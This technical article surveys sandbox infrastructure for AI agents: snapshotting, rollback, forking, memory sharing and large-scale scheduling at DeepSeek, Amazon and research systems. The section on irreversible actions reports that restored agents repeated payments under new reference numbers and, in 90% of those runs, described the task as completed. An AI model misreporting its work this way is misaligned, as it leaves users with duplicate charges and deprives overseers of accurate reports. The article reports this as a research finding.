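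These were data-science scripts, which share many packages, so unrelated repositories would probably gain less. A snapshot can also contain packages the script never requested. If one of them alters other packages when it loads, as a few do, the script will run under slightly different conditions than after a normal start. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest leaving such packages out of the snapshots.

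Snapshots of whole machines need far more storage. Cortex's *Snapshots, copy-on-write, and the economics of agent sandboxes* gives the example of a microVM with 16 GiB of memory and a 128 GiB disk. Saving or restoring it means moving about 144 GiB in the worst case. Cortex now divides memory and disk into chunks, stores identical chunks once, and fetches a chunk only when the microVM reads it.

Vercel, a cloud company whose snapshots save only the disk, sped up restores mainly by keeping copies of the snapshots on the hosts. In about 95% of restores, the host already has the snapshot. The 75th-percentile restore time fell from more than 40 seconds to under one second. When the host has no copy, the platform still has to download and unpack between 200 MB and a few gigabytes.

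A restored machine may not accept commands immediately. In Amazon's tests, CubeSandbox, an open-source system that restores microVMs from snapshots, created a single small sandbox in 0.08 seconds, while the container systems took 1.45 to 2.46 seconds to create somewhat larger ones. But when Amazon requested 10,000 at once, only 7,740 CubeSandbox environments ran their first command successfully. The built-in health check hadn't worked in Amazon's installation and was switched off, so commands could arrive before a machine was ready. In another run, which retried failed first commands, the number rose to 8,860. Amazon's set-up may have caused some of the failures.

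### Loading image data only when a program reads it

Most of a downloaded image goes unused. Huang and colleagues sampled container images at DeepSeek and found that programs read between 4.2% (JavaScript) and 13.3% (Go) of the data. The JavaScript images were 9.6 GB, so programs read only about 400 MB.

Keeping every image on every host isn't practical for DeepSeek. The images and other stored files used in one week totaled more than 130 TB, and the median container image served only three environments within a single job. Downloading images before a job starts would only move the same work earlier.

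DeepSeek therefore keeps the image data on shared storage and copies only an index of file names and locations to the host. The host connects the image to the container, which can start at once. When a program reads a file, the kernel fetches the part of the image that contains it, usually with neighbouring data so that one large request replaces many small ones. Anything the agent writes goes to the host's own disk.

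DeepSeek tested on-demand loading on a real evaluation job that used 8,192 containers on ten machines, with large and varied images. The job finished in about 35 minutes, as fast as when every image was already on the machines. When each machine had to download and unpack complete images first, the job took more than 60 minutes, and container creation lagged for the first 20 minutes. On-demand loading also wrote 57% less data to disk than downloading complete images, about 700 GB per machine instead of more than 1,600 GB.

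Unpacking files separately in each environment causes a similar delay. In another test, DeepSeek supplied the task's code and tools either as a compressed archive, which every environment had to unpack, or as a read-only image, which they could use directly. DeepSeek replayed recorded commands instead of running the model, so only the set-up differed. The job took 79 minutes with archives and 45 minutes with the image.

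With on-demand loading, a program that opens a file for the first time may have to wait for the network. People who run OSWorld on cloud machines notice a similar delay when an application first opens. The delay affects DeepSeek's microVMs more than its containers, because the microVMs' writable disks store the index together with the data, so even looking up a file can require a remote read. The platform limits these reads by fetching 256 KiB at a time and keeping a copy on the host.

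These waits had little effect on the total time in DeepSeek's burst, but its shared storage runs on servers with 20 solid-state drives each and very fast network links. An operator with slower storage might gain less. Amazon decided against on-demand loading because it would have had to install extra storage software on every machine.

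## How is an environment reset, rolled back or copied?

When the next attempt should begin from scratch, the platform can delete the environment and start another. If an agent runs one bad command after forty minutes of useful work, the platform instead needs a rollback, which returns the environment to an earlier point within the same attempt. It may also need a fork, which copies a running environment so that several versions can continue separately. Both have to preserve the agent's earlier work, some of which exists only in the memory of running programs.

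### Files and running programs

Suppose the agent in the date-repair task keeps a Python session open, with the library loaded, for quick experiments. It rewrites the date function, reloads it and finds that the rewrite was a mistake. The platform restores the original source file, but the session still holds the rewritten function in memory. When the agent tries 29 February again, it gets the result of code that is no longer on the disk. If the platform instead restores only the session, the agent's experiments run the original function, while the hidden tests, which load the file, run the rewritten one.

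*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats files and process memory as a pair that a platform must save and restore together. *Waypoint* (DAPLab at Columbia University, 2026) adds that a useful restore point may also need background jobs, shell settings and activated package environments. A desktop's state also includes open windows, the clipboard and the cursor position. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) runs the whole graphical system inside the environment, because an application restored without the program that manages its windows may no longer match what is on the screen.

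Many agent frameworks save only the conversation with the model. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out that this misses the agent's changes to the operating system. On shell-heavy and code-repair tasks, recovery from the chat history alone was correct 8% of the time, compared with 100% for their system, Crab, which also saves the sandbox. Crab tracks what each turn changes and saves only what a later recovery would need. More than 75% of turns changed nothing that a recovery would need.

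Saving just an environment's files can be safe, but only under strict conditions. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that deletes environments between actions and rebuilds them later. Each action must run as a new process, and that process and anything it started must finish before the environment is deleted. Later actions can't depend on an open shell, a network connection or a background server. All lasting changes must be in designated folders, and the conversation must be stored outside the environment. If the agent starts a server that it will need again, TenonAgent keeps the environment running.

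### The usual methods

Dong and colleagues compare the common ways to save and restore an environment. Most of the times below are their rough ranges, but those for recreating an environment and for CRIU, a Linux tool that saves running processes, are averages from their tests on software-repair tasks.

| Method | What it saves | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, recreate and repeat earlier actions | A clean copy of the files and a list of actions | Not comparable | 14.2 s |
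| Git | Files in the project folder | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
| Copying folders | Files in those folders | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s |
| Container commit and restart | The container's changed files | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Disk snapshot | All files on that disk | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s |
| Firecracker VM snapshot | Memory and processor state, but not the disk | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s |
| CRIU plus copied files | Processes and files | 0.57 s | 0.61 s |

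Recreating an environment means copying its files, restarting the program that carries out the agent's actions, and repeating those actions. This is simple, but it is slow if the agent is far into a task. In one case it took 14.2 seconds, of which copying files took only 4%, restarting the program and reloading its indexes took 45%, and repeating the actions took 51%. Repeated actions may also turn out differently, because timing and replies from other services can change.

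Git suits coding tasks because the project is often in a Git repository already. *AgentRewind* (2026) keeps a separate repository outside the agent's working folder, so its records don't mix with the project's history. It records the folder after every step. To return to an earlier point, it deletes files that didn't exist then and restores the old versions of the others. Like any method based on Git, it can restore only the files that Git tracks.

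A container commit saves the container's changed files as a new image layer. It doesn't save running programs, and having to start them again makes a restore take at least a second. A disk snapshot doesn't save running programs either, but it is faster because the storage system only marks the current version of the disk and keeps later changes separate.

Cortex divides a microVM's state into three parts: the processor and simulated devices, the memory, and the disk. Firecracker saves the first two, and the operator has to save the disk at the same moment. A whole-VM snapshot captures every running program without program-specific handling, but it also includes the VM's kernel and everything else in memory. After a restore, the platform has to wait until the machine responds again.

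CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) saves a group of related processes with their memory, threads, open files and process numbers, and can rebuild them later. It normally writes all of their memory to disk, and each restored copy then has its own full set of memory, even for data that never changes. CRIU records which files are open but not their contents, so a second method has to save the files as they were at the moment the processes were saved.

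An agent framework can support more than one method. DAPLab's *StateFork give agents a rewind button* (2026) describes a common interface to several of them, which also lets researchers compare them on the same task. How often to save depends on the purpose. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the British government's AI Security Institute, can save a checkpoint every few turns so that a crashed evaluation doesn't have to start over. A search that constantly goes back to earlier points may need a checkpoint after every action.

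### Overlay file systems and copy-on-write

Most of these methods copy far more than the agent has changed. Dong and colleagues found that agents repairing software changed an average of 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files in each step. Copy-on-write avoids the extra copying by letting several environments share the same data and copying a piece only when one of them changes it.

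An overlay file system applies this idea to files by presenting a stack of layers as a single folder tree. The lower layers are read-only and usually come from the image, while the top layer is writable. When a program opens a file, the system looks for it in the top layer first and then works downwards. When a program changes a file from a lower layer, the system copies the file into the top layer and changes the copy. A deleted file stays in its lower layer, but a marker in the top layer hides it.

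In the date-repair task, the top layer might contain only one edited source file and a few temporary files. The platform resets the environment's files by replacing the top layer with an empty one. Ten agents can work on the task at once, each with its own top layer, while sharing a single copy of the image.

The standard Linux overlay file system has two drawbacks for rollback. It normally copies a whole file even if the agent changes one line. It also fixes the stack of layers when it is mounted, so changing the stack means unmounting the file system, which isn't possible while a program has files open on it. DeepSeek also builds its environments from overlay layers, but according to Dong and colleagues, it combines them only when it creates an environment and doesn't roll back running sandboxes.

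Copy-on-write also works on pieces of a disk. Cortex, for example, divides a disk into 16 MiB chunks for its snapshots, so if an agent changes 20 chunks, a snapshot adds at most 320 MiB of new data, even for a 128 GiB disk.

The Linux system call fork copies a running process, including its memory. The original and the copy share memory until one of them writes to a page, a small block of typically 4 KB, and the kernel then makes a separate copy of that page. This is fast even for a large process. However, *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that fork copies only the thread that calls it. A program with background threads may therefore crash or freeze in the copy. Fork also doesn't copy a group of cooperating processes, such as those of a browser.

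### DeltaBox step by step

DeltaBox, which Dong and colleagues built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei, combines switchable file layers with copied processes. It runs in a Firecracker microVM. The process it saves is a worker, the program inside the environment that carries out the agent's actions. After each action, DeltaBox does the following:

1. The worker finishes the action and waits, so no file is half-written.
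2. The worker forks. The copy freezes immediately and becomes a template for this point in the task.
3. DeltaBox makes the top file layer read-only and places an empty writable layer above it.
4. In the background, CRIU writes the memory that has changed to disk as a backup.

The save happens while the model generates its next action, so the agent doesn't have to wait for it. A separate program holds the connection to the model, because a frozen process with an open connection might not work properly when it resumes.

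To roll back, DeltaBox stops the current worker, switches to the file layers recorded for the chosen save point, and forks the frozen template to create a new worker. The file switch and the fork can run at the same time. The new worker receives no command until both are complete, so it can't act on files from the wrong save point. It then continues from the instruction after the save.

DeltaBox supplies a kernel module that changes Linux's overlay software so that layers can be switched under a running program. Without this change, the worker would have to restart, which took 0.4 to 17 seconds in the tests. When a program next accesses a file it has kept open since before the switch, the module looks the file up again in the new stack. DeltaBox also uses a storage format that copies only the changed 4 KB blocks of a file.

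Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox on tree searches over problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Each search made about 26 saves and 28 restores. The researchers compared DeltaBox with self-hosted versions of two sandbox systems that save whole virtual machines.

| System | Average save | Average restore | Total time relative to the model's and actions' own time |
|---|---|---|---|
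| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | 1.01–1.02 times |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | 1.64–1.86 times |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms | 1.74–2.04 times |

Saving and restoring took 39 to 51% of the total time on E2B and CubeSandbox, and 1 to 2% on DeltaBox. These shares come from replays of 12 recorded searches with a fairly small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. With a slower model or longer tests, the same delays would make up a smaller share.

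The systems also differ in what they save. E2B and CubeSandbox save a whole machine and normally give each branch of a search its own. DeltaBox keeps the branches of a task in one VM, where they share a kernel. It doesn't save files outside the task's repository, so a package installed elsewhere on the disk would survive a rollback.

The 1.86 ms restore also requires the worker to have a single thread and no other programs running. If the agent has left a web server running, DeltaBox must restore from the CRIU copy instead. CRIU restores averaged 9.29 ms in the test, where DeltaBox used them in place of templates it had removed to save memory. That is still fast, but the test didn't show how long a restore takes with a large server or browser running.

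Frozen templates also use memory, and without limits, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 saves. DeltaBox can cap the number of templates and remove points the search can no longer return to. It can also skip saves after actions that only read files, which made up 77% of the saves in one test. To restore a skipped point, it goes back to the last full save and repeats the reads.

### Many copies from one point

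An agent following a single sequence of actions needs a rollback only when something goes wrong, but a tree search goes back routinely. The search program picks a promising point, lets the agent try one or more next actions, scores the results, then picks another point, which may be many steps back. In the date-repair task, it might return several times to the point where the agent had reproduced the crash but hadn't yet changed anything. Each alternative has to start from the same files and running programs, or the scores won't be comparable.

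During a search, DeltaBox also saves the environment's state before running tests and restores it after collecting the result, so the tests' temporary files don't affect later steps.

Reinforcement learning also needs copies, because a common method, GRPO, scores each attempt relative to a group of attempts at the same task, and the whole group has to start from the same state. Some newer methods also start extra attempts from the middle of an existing one, so that several attempts share the same opening steps.

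When training waits for each batch of attempts, slow copying leaves the graphics processors idle. Dong and colleagues express the share of time the processors are busy as

$$U_{\text{sync}} = \frac{T_{\text{gen}} + T_{\text{train}}}{T_{\text{sandbox}} + T_{\text{gen}} + T_{\text{train}}}$$

Here $T_{\text{sandbox}}$ is the time to create all the environments, $T_{\text{gen}}$ is the time the model takes to produce its actions, and $T_{\text{train}}$ is the time to update the model. For groups of 16 and 64, the formula gives 95–97% with DeltaBox, 66–67% with E2B and 47–57% with CubeSandbox. These are estimates, not results from a training run, because the parts were measured separately on a small model.

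Many training systems don't wait in this way, and at Amazon creating environments took up very little of the training time. Slow copying can still matter in these systems, because the model keeps changing while an attempt is under way. Dong and colleagues estimated that, with 64 attempts at a time, the model would go through 0.81 updates with DeltaBox, 1.58 with E2B and 2.71 with CubeSandbox before an attempt was used.

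Memory can be a tighter limit than time. At 4 GB per environment, 256 simultaneous attempts need about 1 TB. BunshinRL forks whole containers and lets the copies share unchanged memory. Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues found that one desktop from the OSWorld benchmark and 16 copies of it used 10.0 GB in total with BunshinRL, 12.3 GB with AgentENV, which forks microVMs, and 17.8 GB with CRIU. Each extra BunshinRL copy added about 0.5 GB, partly for its own screen memory.

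BunshinRL also saves time by reusing earlier attempts at a task. As long as a new attempt runs exactly the same commands as an earlier one from the same start, BunshinRL returns the recorded output. It forks the saved environment where the two attempts diverge. It also runs likely next commands in a spare copy while the model is still generating its response, and discards the copy if the guess was wrong. Together, the two techniques cut one pass through the training tasks from 20.8 to 17.0 minutes, and the average scores stayed the same.

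However, reusing recorded output makes the attempts less independent. If a test sometimes fails at random and a failure is recorded, every attempt that reuses that result gets the same failure. Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues acknowledge that shared random outcomes can change what the model learns. Their experiments used one graphics processor and at most five passes, so they provide little evidence about long training runs.

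### TimeTravelContainer and Planarian

DeltaBox and BunshinRL need additions to the Linux kernel, which users often can't install on a shared computing cluster or a company laptop. TimeTravelContainer, from NVIDIA, needs neither kernel changes nor administrator rights. It builds on gVisor, the kernel rewritten as an ordinary program. Because gVisor keeps track of the container's processes, files and internal connections, TimeTravelContainer can copy them within that program. The original container and its copy share memory, and TimeTravelContainer copies a page when one of them writes to it.

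Guo and colleagues tested forking with chip-design software, which is slow to start and holds large amounts of data in memory. The usual way to copy a session of the layout program Innovus is to save the design, start a second Innovus and load the design there. This took 86.5 seconds for one chip, while a fork took 1.03 seconds. For a larger chip, the times were 185.7 and 3.01 seconds.

Copies of the larger chip's session also share less memory as the agents work. With six sessions, forking saved 72% of the memory at first, but only 34% after each session had run checks and made edits. With two sessions, the saving fell to 24%, which is below the 31–72% range in the paper's summary.

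In another experiment, an agent repaired layout errors and tested each candidate fix in the program KLayout. Forking a prepared session instead of starting KLayout each time roughly halved the total time on small designs. On the largest design, ten rounds took 2.5 hours instead of 23.7. All these runs used fixed commands without a language model, and they were compared with the tools' own slow start-up. Guo and colleagues didn't measure TimeTravelContainer against DeltaBox, so the experiments don't show which forks faster. For software that makes many system calls, gVisor's overhead would probably cancel some of the time saved.

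*Planarian* focuses more on what a rollback covers than on the speed of a single copy. It runs the agent's commands in a container, saves the processes with CRIU, and snapshots the disk with the ZFS file system. To take a snapshot, it waits for running commands to finish, freezes the container, saves the processes and disk, and records how many requests the agent has sent to outside services. The snapshot becomes available for rollback only if every part succeeds.

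CRIU can save just the memory that has changed since the last save, but the first save after a restore normally has to include all of a process's memory. This is because the kernel marks each memory page that a program changes, and restoring a process marks all of its pages. Planarian clears the marks just before the process resumes. In a test with 8 GB of memory, this made the first save after a rollback 11 times faster.

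Planarian restores the environment but not the agent's conversation, because an agent that forgot the failed attempt might make the same mistake again. The agent also receives a note explaining which state it is now in, since it might otherwise look for files that the rollback had removed.

Guo, Chen and colleagues, who built the snapshot system Planarian, had a model play the platform game Mario for 100 steps. An agent that could return to earlier points scored 15 times as high as one without snapshots. In Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, the scores were 1.4 times as high. Part of the gain may come from the pauses that snapshots cause, since agents that took snapshots but couldn't go back also scored higher than agents that took none. On administration and database tasks, Planarian added only 1 to 3% to the completion time, largely because it could save snapshots while the model was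 thinking.

| System | Where it runs | How it copies processes | How it copies files | Changes to outside services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | MicroVM with an extra kernel module | Forks a frozen process, or uses CRIU | Switchable overlay layers | Not undone |
| BunshinRL | Containers with an extra kernel module | Shares memory between containers | Disk snapshot plus overlay layers | Not undone |
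| TimeTravelContainer | gVisor containers, no administrator rights | Shares memory within gVisor | Copies files when they change | Not covered |
| Planarian | Podman containers with ZFS storage | CRIU, saving only changes | ZFS snapshots | Undone for supported database requests |

### What no snapshot can undo

A snapshot covers only the environment, so a rollback can't recall an email the agent has sent or recover money it has paid. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, notes that such actions often can't be literally undone because the agent doesn't own the systems it has changed. Of the 435 works the survey covers, only 27 offer any kind of rollback.

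Some actions can be undone by performing their opposite. Planarian places a program between the agent and a database. Before a request changes any rows, the program saves their old contents in the same transaction. To roll back, it works through the requests in reverse order, restoring changed and deleted rows and removing new ones. It rejects requests that it can't reverse.

This works only if nobody else changes the same data in the meantime. The prototype so far handles only databases, and it can't give two forks separate versions of a remote database unless the service supports branches. Without that support, a forked environment loses access to the database through Planarian.

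The opposite action to a payment is a refund, which returns the money but doesn't erase the charge. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged twice.

Rollback can also cause a duplicate payment. If something fails after an agent pays a bill, the platform may restore a point before the payment. If the conversation is rolled back too, the agent has no record of having paid and pays again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with a simulated bank that recognized repeated payments by their reference number. This protection works for ordinary software, which would send the same number again, but the restored agent made up a new number each time, so the bank treated the payment as new. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate, and none of the ten without a restore did.

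A restored agent may also regain a single-use approval that it has already used. Zheng and colleagues tested a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine, and it accepted the reused approval in both trials. A service that kept a list of used approvals rejected it. Zheng and colleagues also collected reports of repeated actions from 12 agent frameworks and found that none guaranteed that an action would happen only once.

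One remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that a service uses to carry out a request at most once. Li tested such keys on a related problem, in which an agent doesn't know whether a request that timed out went through. When every service accepted keys, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. Reusing the original key for a delayed request never caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the second. Li suggests that the harness assign one key to each intended action. For this to help after a rollback, the harness would have to store the key outside the state it restores.

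Agents are also unlikely to report the problem themselves. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, they described the task as completed.

Another approach is to record the service's reply and return it if the restored agent makes the same request. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), Crab does this so that an agent doesn't repeat completed actions. But a restored agent may word its request differently, so Zheng and colleagues propose a system called ACRFence, in which a second language model would compare the new request with the recorded one. If both have the same purpose, the agent would get the old reply. If the recipient or the amount differs, ACRFence would block the request until somebody explicitly starts a new branch. Zheng and colleagues hadn't built ACRFence when they proposed it, and they warn that the second model could misjudge a request or be tricked.

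A platform can also prevent outside effects until it selects a branch to keep. BunshinRL can restrict network access in the copies that run guessed commands. It also closes outside connections whenever it forks an environment, since a remote server can't distinguish between messages from different copies. For training and tests, the service an agent uses can often run inside the environment. In BunshinRL's web-shopping tasks, the shop and its database share a container with the browser, so a rollback also undoes the agent's orders.

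## How can one platform run hundreds of thousands of environments?

DeepSeek runs its sandbox platform, DSec, on groups of machines it calls scale units. One unit has about 160 machines, with roughly 30,000 processor cores and 250 TB of memory in total. According to Huang and colleagues, a unit serves about 3 million environments on a typical day. At peak, about 380,000 exist at once, or roughly 2,400 per machine.

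Three million environments a day is an average of about 35 per second, but the unit creates more than 5,000 per second at peak times, over 140 times the average. Demand is this uneven because a training or evaluation job needs its environments before it can start, so it requests thousands of them at once.

Amazon's Sandman service has a much smaller load, but Yan and colleagues describe the same pattern.

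| | DeepSeek, one scale unit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | About 3 million a day | 3.1 million in two weeks |
| Average rate | About 35 per second | About 2.6 per second |
| Peak rate | Over 5,000 created per second | 132 requested in one second |
| Most at once | About 380,000 | 11,858 |
| Promises more memory and processor time than it has | Yes | No |

Amazon's record of 11,858 came from a later expansion that used very small environments, each with a tenth of a processor and 128 MiB of memory.

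When DeepSeek's own machines are more than 80% busy, DSec sends some new containers to rented cloud servers. Only containers whose image files DeepSeek has already copied to the cloud can run there, but 30 TB of these files is enough for 70% of container tasks. In one unit, 200 rented machines take about 30% of the overflow.

A single unit is no longer enough for DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's report on a model trained with DSec, reports demand for millions of simultaneous environments. Dividing the machines into units also limits the damage from accidents, because an experiment that uses up one unit's memory can't take memory from experiments in another.

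### From request to expiry

In the date-repair task, the training program would send DSec a request for a container. The request goes through six stages:

1. **Authorization.** An access service checks who sent the request and what they may do. Each project has a quota. An agent can create a subproject and pass on part of its quota, but it can't grant rights that it doesn't have.
2. **Choice of machine.** A program called the placement engine rules out machines that are unhealthy or lack the right hardware. It picks a few of the others at random and chooses the least loaded.
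3. **Local admission.** A program on the chosen machine, called the edge, checks how much capacity is really free. If there is too little, it refuses and the placement engine tries another machine.
4. **Creation.** The edge prepares the storage, applies the network rules and starts the container. Image data arrives as programs read it.
5. **Use.** Each command travels through a gateway to the edge, and from there to a small program inside the environment that passes it to a shell session. If the edge loses contact with that program, it marks the environment as failed.
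6. **Expiry.** The training program stops the environment, or its time limit runs out. The edge then frees the resources.

The gateway is the only connection between the trusted training servers and the environments, which run untrusted code. It keeps no records of individual environments. Each environment's identifier contains the name of the machine it runs on, so any copy of the gateway can forward a command to it. DeepSeek can therefore add copies as the load grows.

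The second stage chooses at random because the placement engine's information is always slightly out of date. If every copy of the engine chose the machine that looked emptiest, thousands of requests could land on it before the next update. Random sampling spreads them out. Each copy also adds its own latest placements to the last known figures. The copies don't coordinate with one another, which saves time during a burst, and the edge catches the resulting mistakes.

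Amazon runs its environments on Kubernetes, where a burst of new environments can fail if too many land on the same machine. In a test with 1,000 environments, the default scheduler put up to 65 on one machine, and 254 failed to get a network address on the first attempt. When Sandman requested an even spread, no machine received more than three, and none failed. Yan and colleagues ran each batch only once, one after the other, so cluster conditions may have changed in between.

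The shared services that process new requests can also become a bottleneck, even when plenty of machines are free. Sandman therefore limits how fast it submits requests. In a burst of 10,000 requests, half of the environments were running commands after 116 seconds and all of them after 308 seconds. The open-source system agent-sandbox delivered only 1,124 of 10,000 environments with its default settings. After the Amazon team added a rate limit and retries, it delivered all 10,000.

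Some environments also outlive the program that requested them. If a training program gives up waiting, the platform may still finish creating the environment while a second request creates another. One Amazon stress test had at least 4,181 more environments than agents to use them. Sandman now tracks each accepted request until it has handed over the environment or deleted it. DSec also removes abandoned environments when their time limits expire.

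### Idle processors and occupied memory

About 90% of DeepSeek's containers and microVMs use, on average, no more than 5% of the processor time they request, because they mostly wait for the model. In sampled runs at Amazon, environments spent 74 to 91% of their time waiting for the model.

Running programs and the files the kernel caches still occupy memory. DeepSeek's median microVM lasts 15.5 minutes, slightly less than its median container, and some microVMs and containers last for hours.

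An operator can take advantage of this by overcommitting, which means promising environments more resources in total than the machine has. The example request from Huang and colleagues is for four cores and 4 GB of memory. If all 380,000 environments had requested that much, the operator would have overcommitted one unit's cores by a factor of about 50 and its memory by a factor of six. Actual requests vary, so this is only an illustration.

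Amazon reserves all the processors and memory that each environment requests, rather than overcommitting its machines. A typical environment requests two processors and 8 GiB of memory, and one type of machine has enough processors for 46 of these but enough memory for only 21. In a sample of 198 environments, average use was 10.5% of the requested processor time and 1.9% of the requested memory. Most of the capacity therefore goes unused, but no environment loses its requested memory to another.

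The averages also hide short bursts. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 144 coding tasks performed by Claude Code. An environment usually needed about 185 MB of memory, but running tests or installing packages raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, typically for one or two seconds. In the most extreme task, memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average of 264 MB. Reserving enough memory for such peaks would limit a 128 GB machine to between 32 and 64 environments, but if the platform reserved only the average, the kernel could kill a program in the middle of a test.

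In those tasks, the model's reasoning took 40 to 45% of the time, well below the share spent waiting at Amazon. This is partly because Zheng and colleagues included the time to start the container and the agent, which made up 31 to 48% of the total.

The financial case for overcommitting depends on how much the environments cost relative to the model. Amazon put the cost of its sandboxes at a few percent of its GPU costs. *TideSand* compares sandbox costs with the price of using a commercial model. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, processors and memory made up 16.4% of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol and 74.2% with the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Idle environments therefore account for a larger share of the total cost as models get cheaper.

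### Fitting more environments on one machine

One of DeepSeek's two methods for saving memory in microVMs removes the duplicate copies of image data that the host and each microVM otherwise keep. DSec presents the image to the microVM as if it were a piece of memory, which the host fills from a single copy. All microVMs on the machine that use the same image can then share that copy. In a test with a real training workload, this cut peak memory use by 40.2%.

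The method has drawbacks. The microVM's kernel keeps a 64-byte record for every 4 KiB of the shared disk. These records take up 1/64 of the disk's size, so a 128 GB disk uses 2 GB of the microVM's memory. Reading data for the first time can also be slower, and peak processor use in the test rose from 26.5% to 41.4%. DeepSeek therefore shares only the read-only images and tools this way, and uses the second method for large writable disks.

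The second method returns unused memory to the host. A monitor inside the microVM samples how programs use cached file data and removes data from the cache if no program has read it for a while. The microVM then reports the free memory in blocks of 2 MiB, and the host takes it back. Memory use summed over the whole test fell by 21.2%. The peak hardly changed, probably because the monitor has to wait before it can identify unused data. Combining the two methods gave the lowest memory use.

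Processor time needs different treatment because a few tasks can't wait. For example, an agent playing a game may have a fixed time for each move. DSec classifies each environment's work as urgent or background, and runs background work only when no urgent work is ready. But each core runs two threads at once, so a background task on one thread still slows down an urgent task on the other. DSec therefore also keeps background tasks off a core's second thread while an urgent task is using the first.

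Huang and colleagues tested this with a chess program. When background work filled half of the machine's capacity, each step took 45.2% longer than with no background work. Giving the chess program priority improved this by at most 3.4%. Giving it priority and also separating the threads reduced the slowdown to 17.3%. The remaining slowdown comes mainly from lower processor speeds under heavy load and competition for the shared cache and memory access.

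*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a later change in which DeepSeek split each machine along its hardware layout, so that a group of containers uses only the cores and memory closest to each other. This raised the number of containers a machine can run without a measurable slowdown from about 1,000 to more than 2,500. Huang and colleagues report stable operation with at least 3,200, which doesn't rule out some slowdown.

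All of these figures come from DeepSeek itself. The load figures describe its production system. The team ran the memory and processor experiments on a separate cluster of ten machines, where it also tested image loading and layered images. It didn't evaluate the links between DSec and the training software, which include pausing, recovery and the controls on misbehaving agents.

### When training stops halfway

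DeepSeek regularly interrupts training jobs so that other jobs can use the graphics processors. An interrupted job's environments may contain hours of work, so DSec can't delete them, but leaving them running would take up memory while the job waits. The training software therefore signals DSec to pause them all.

DSec pauses a container by freezing its processes and moving their memory to disk. To resume the container, DSec starts reading the memory back and unfreezes the processes. For a microVM, DSec saves a snapshot of memory and processor state, shuts the microVM down, and later restores it from the snapshot. Any new command to a paused environment wakes it automatically, so the training software doesn't have to resume it separately.

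Resuming an interrupted task requires the agent's progress as well as its environment. Before DeepSeek-V4.1, the agent loop, which passes commands and results between the model and the environment, ran on the training machines. An interruption destroyed the loop but left the environment intact, including the edited file in the date-repair task. DeepSeek recovered the loop from a log of commands. The restarted loop repeated the same steps, and the platform returned the recorded results instead of running the commands again.

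DeepSeek has since moved the loop to DSec. One environment holds the agent's harness and tools, and a second container manages the attempt and communicates with the training job. Together they hold the full state of the attempt, so when the training job gets its graphics processors back, it can reconnect and continue without replaying anything. The training software also no longer needs its own recovery code.

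Amazon instead runs its agent loops as part of the training job, and Kubernetes deletes the environments when the main training container disappears. This prevents leftover environments, but the work in them is lost. DeepSeek's arrangement is better suited to long attempts that the operator expects to interrupt. One drawback is that it puts the harness in the same environment as the agent's tools, whereas Willison's prototypes keep the harness outside so that the agent can't modify it.

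Huang and colleagues don't report how long pausing and resuming take or how much memory they free. *TenonAgent*, which deletes idle environments and rebuilds them later where this is safe, offers some small-scale evidence. All tasks succeeded even when the agents' combined memory requests reached 8.6 times what the machine had. A test with 8 GB of memory and up to 34 agents at once had no out-of-memory failures. Without the component that limits memory growth, the test had three and took 44% longer.

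### Sharing a machine without distorting measurements

Some agents have to make programs faster. They run a program, measure how long it takes, change the code and measure again. If another environment uses half the processor during the second measurement, a good change may look like a bad one. Checking the program's output won't reveal this error, because the output is still correct.

In November 2026, researchers mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, presented TideSand, which addresses this problem. Like DSec, TideSand overcommits machines. DSec checks a machine's capacity when it creates an environment, but many environments may later become active at once. TideSand checks before each tool call, which is a command or other operation that the model requests.

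A platform can run this many environments by placing a program between the agent and the model. When the model's response contains a demanding command, the program holds the response back until the machine has enough free capacity. To the agent, the delay looks like a slow model. Once the command starts, it should run at full speed, so any measurement it makes should be accurate.

TideSand first has to estimate how many cores the command will need. It takes the highest use in the environment's last three demanding calls, $\hat{d}$, and compares it with the environment's limit, $L$. The reservation $r$ is

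$$r = \begin{cases} L & \text{if } \hat{d} \ge L/2 \\ \max(\hat{d},\, g) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $g$ is what the environment uses between calls. The response goes through when

$$U + P + r \le 0.7\,C$$

Here $C$ is the number of cores on the machine and $U$ is the number in use. $P$ covers commands that started in the last ten seconds and don't yet show up fully in the measurements. A similar rule applies to memory traffic.

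The test machine offered 56 cores to the environments, so their combined limit was 39.2. Suppose an environment with its own limit of eight cores peaked at two, five and three cores in its last three calls. Five is more than half of eight, so TideSand reserves all eight. If the other environments account for 33 cores, the total is 41, which is over the combined limit, so the command has to wait.

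When memory is more than 90% full, TideSand moves data to disk from environments that are waiting for the model, and reads it back before their next command starts. In case its estimates are wrong, it also saves a few environments before commands that could cause a spike. If the machine stays overloaded for three seconds, TideSand stops some of those commands, restores the saved environments, and runs the commands again later. It saved an environment for fewer than 3% of calls and rolled back fewer than 0.5%.

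The researchers recorded agents on three benchmarks and replayed the recordings under different rules, so that every system received the same commands. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as a system that reserves each environment's full allowance. They also counted how many calls took less than 10% longer than on an uncontested machine. At similar speeds, TideSand had 7 to 44% more of these calls than simpler systems that overcommit.

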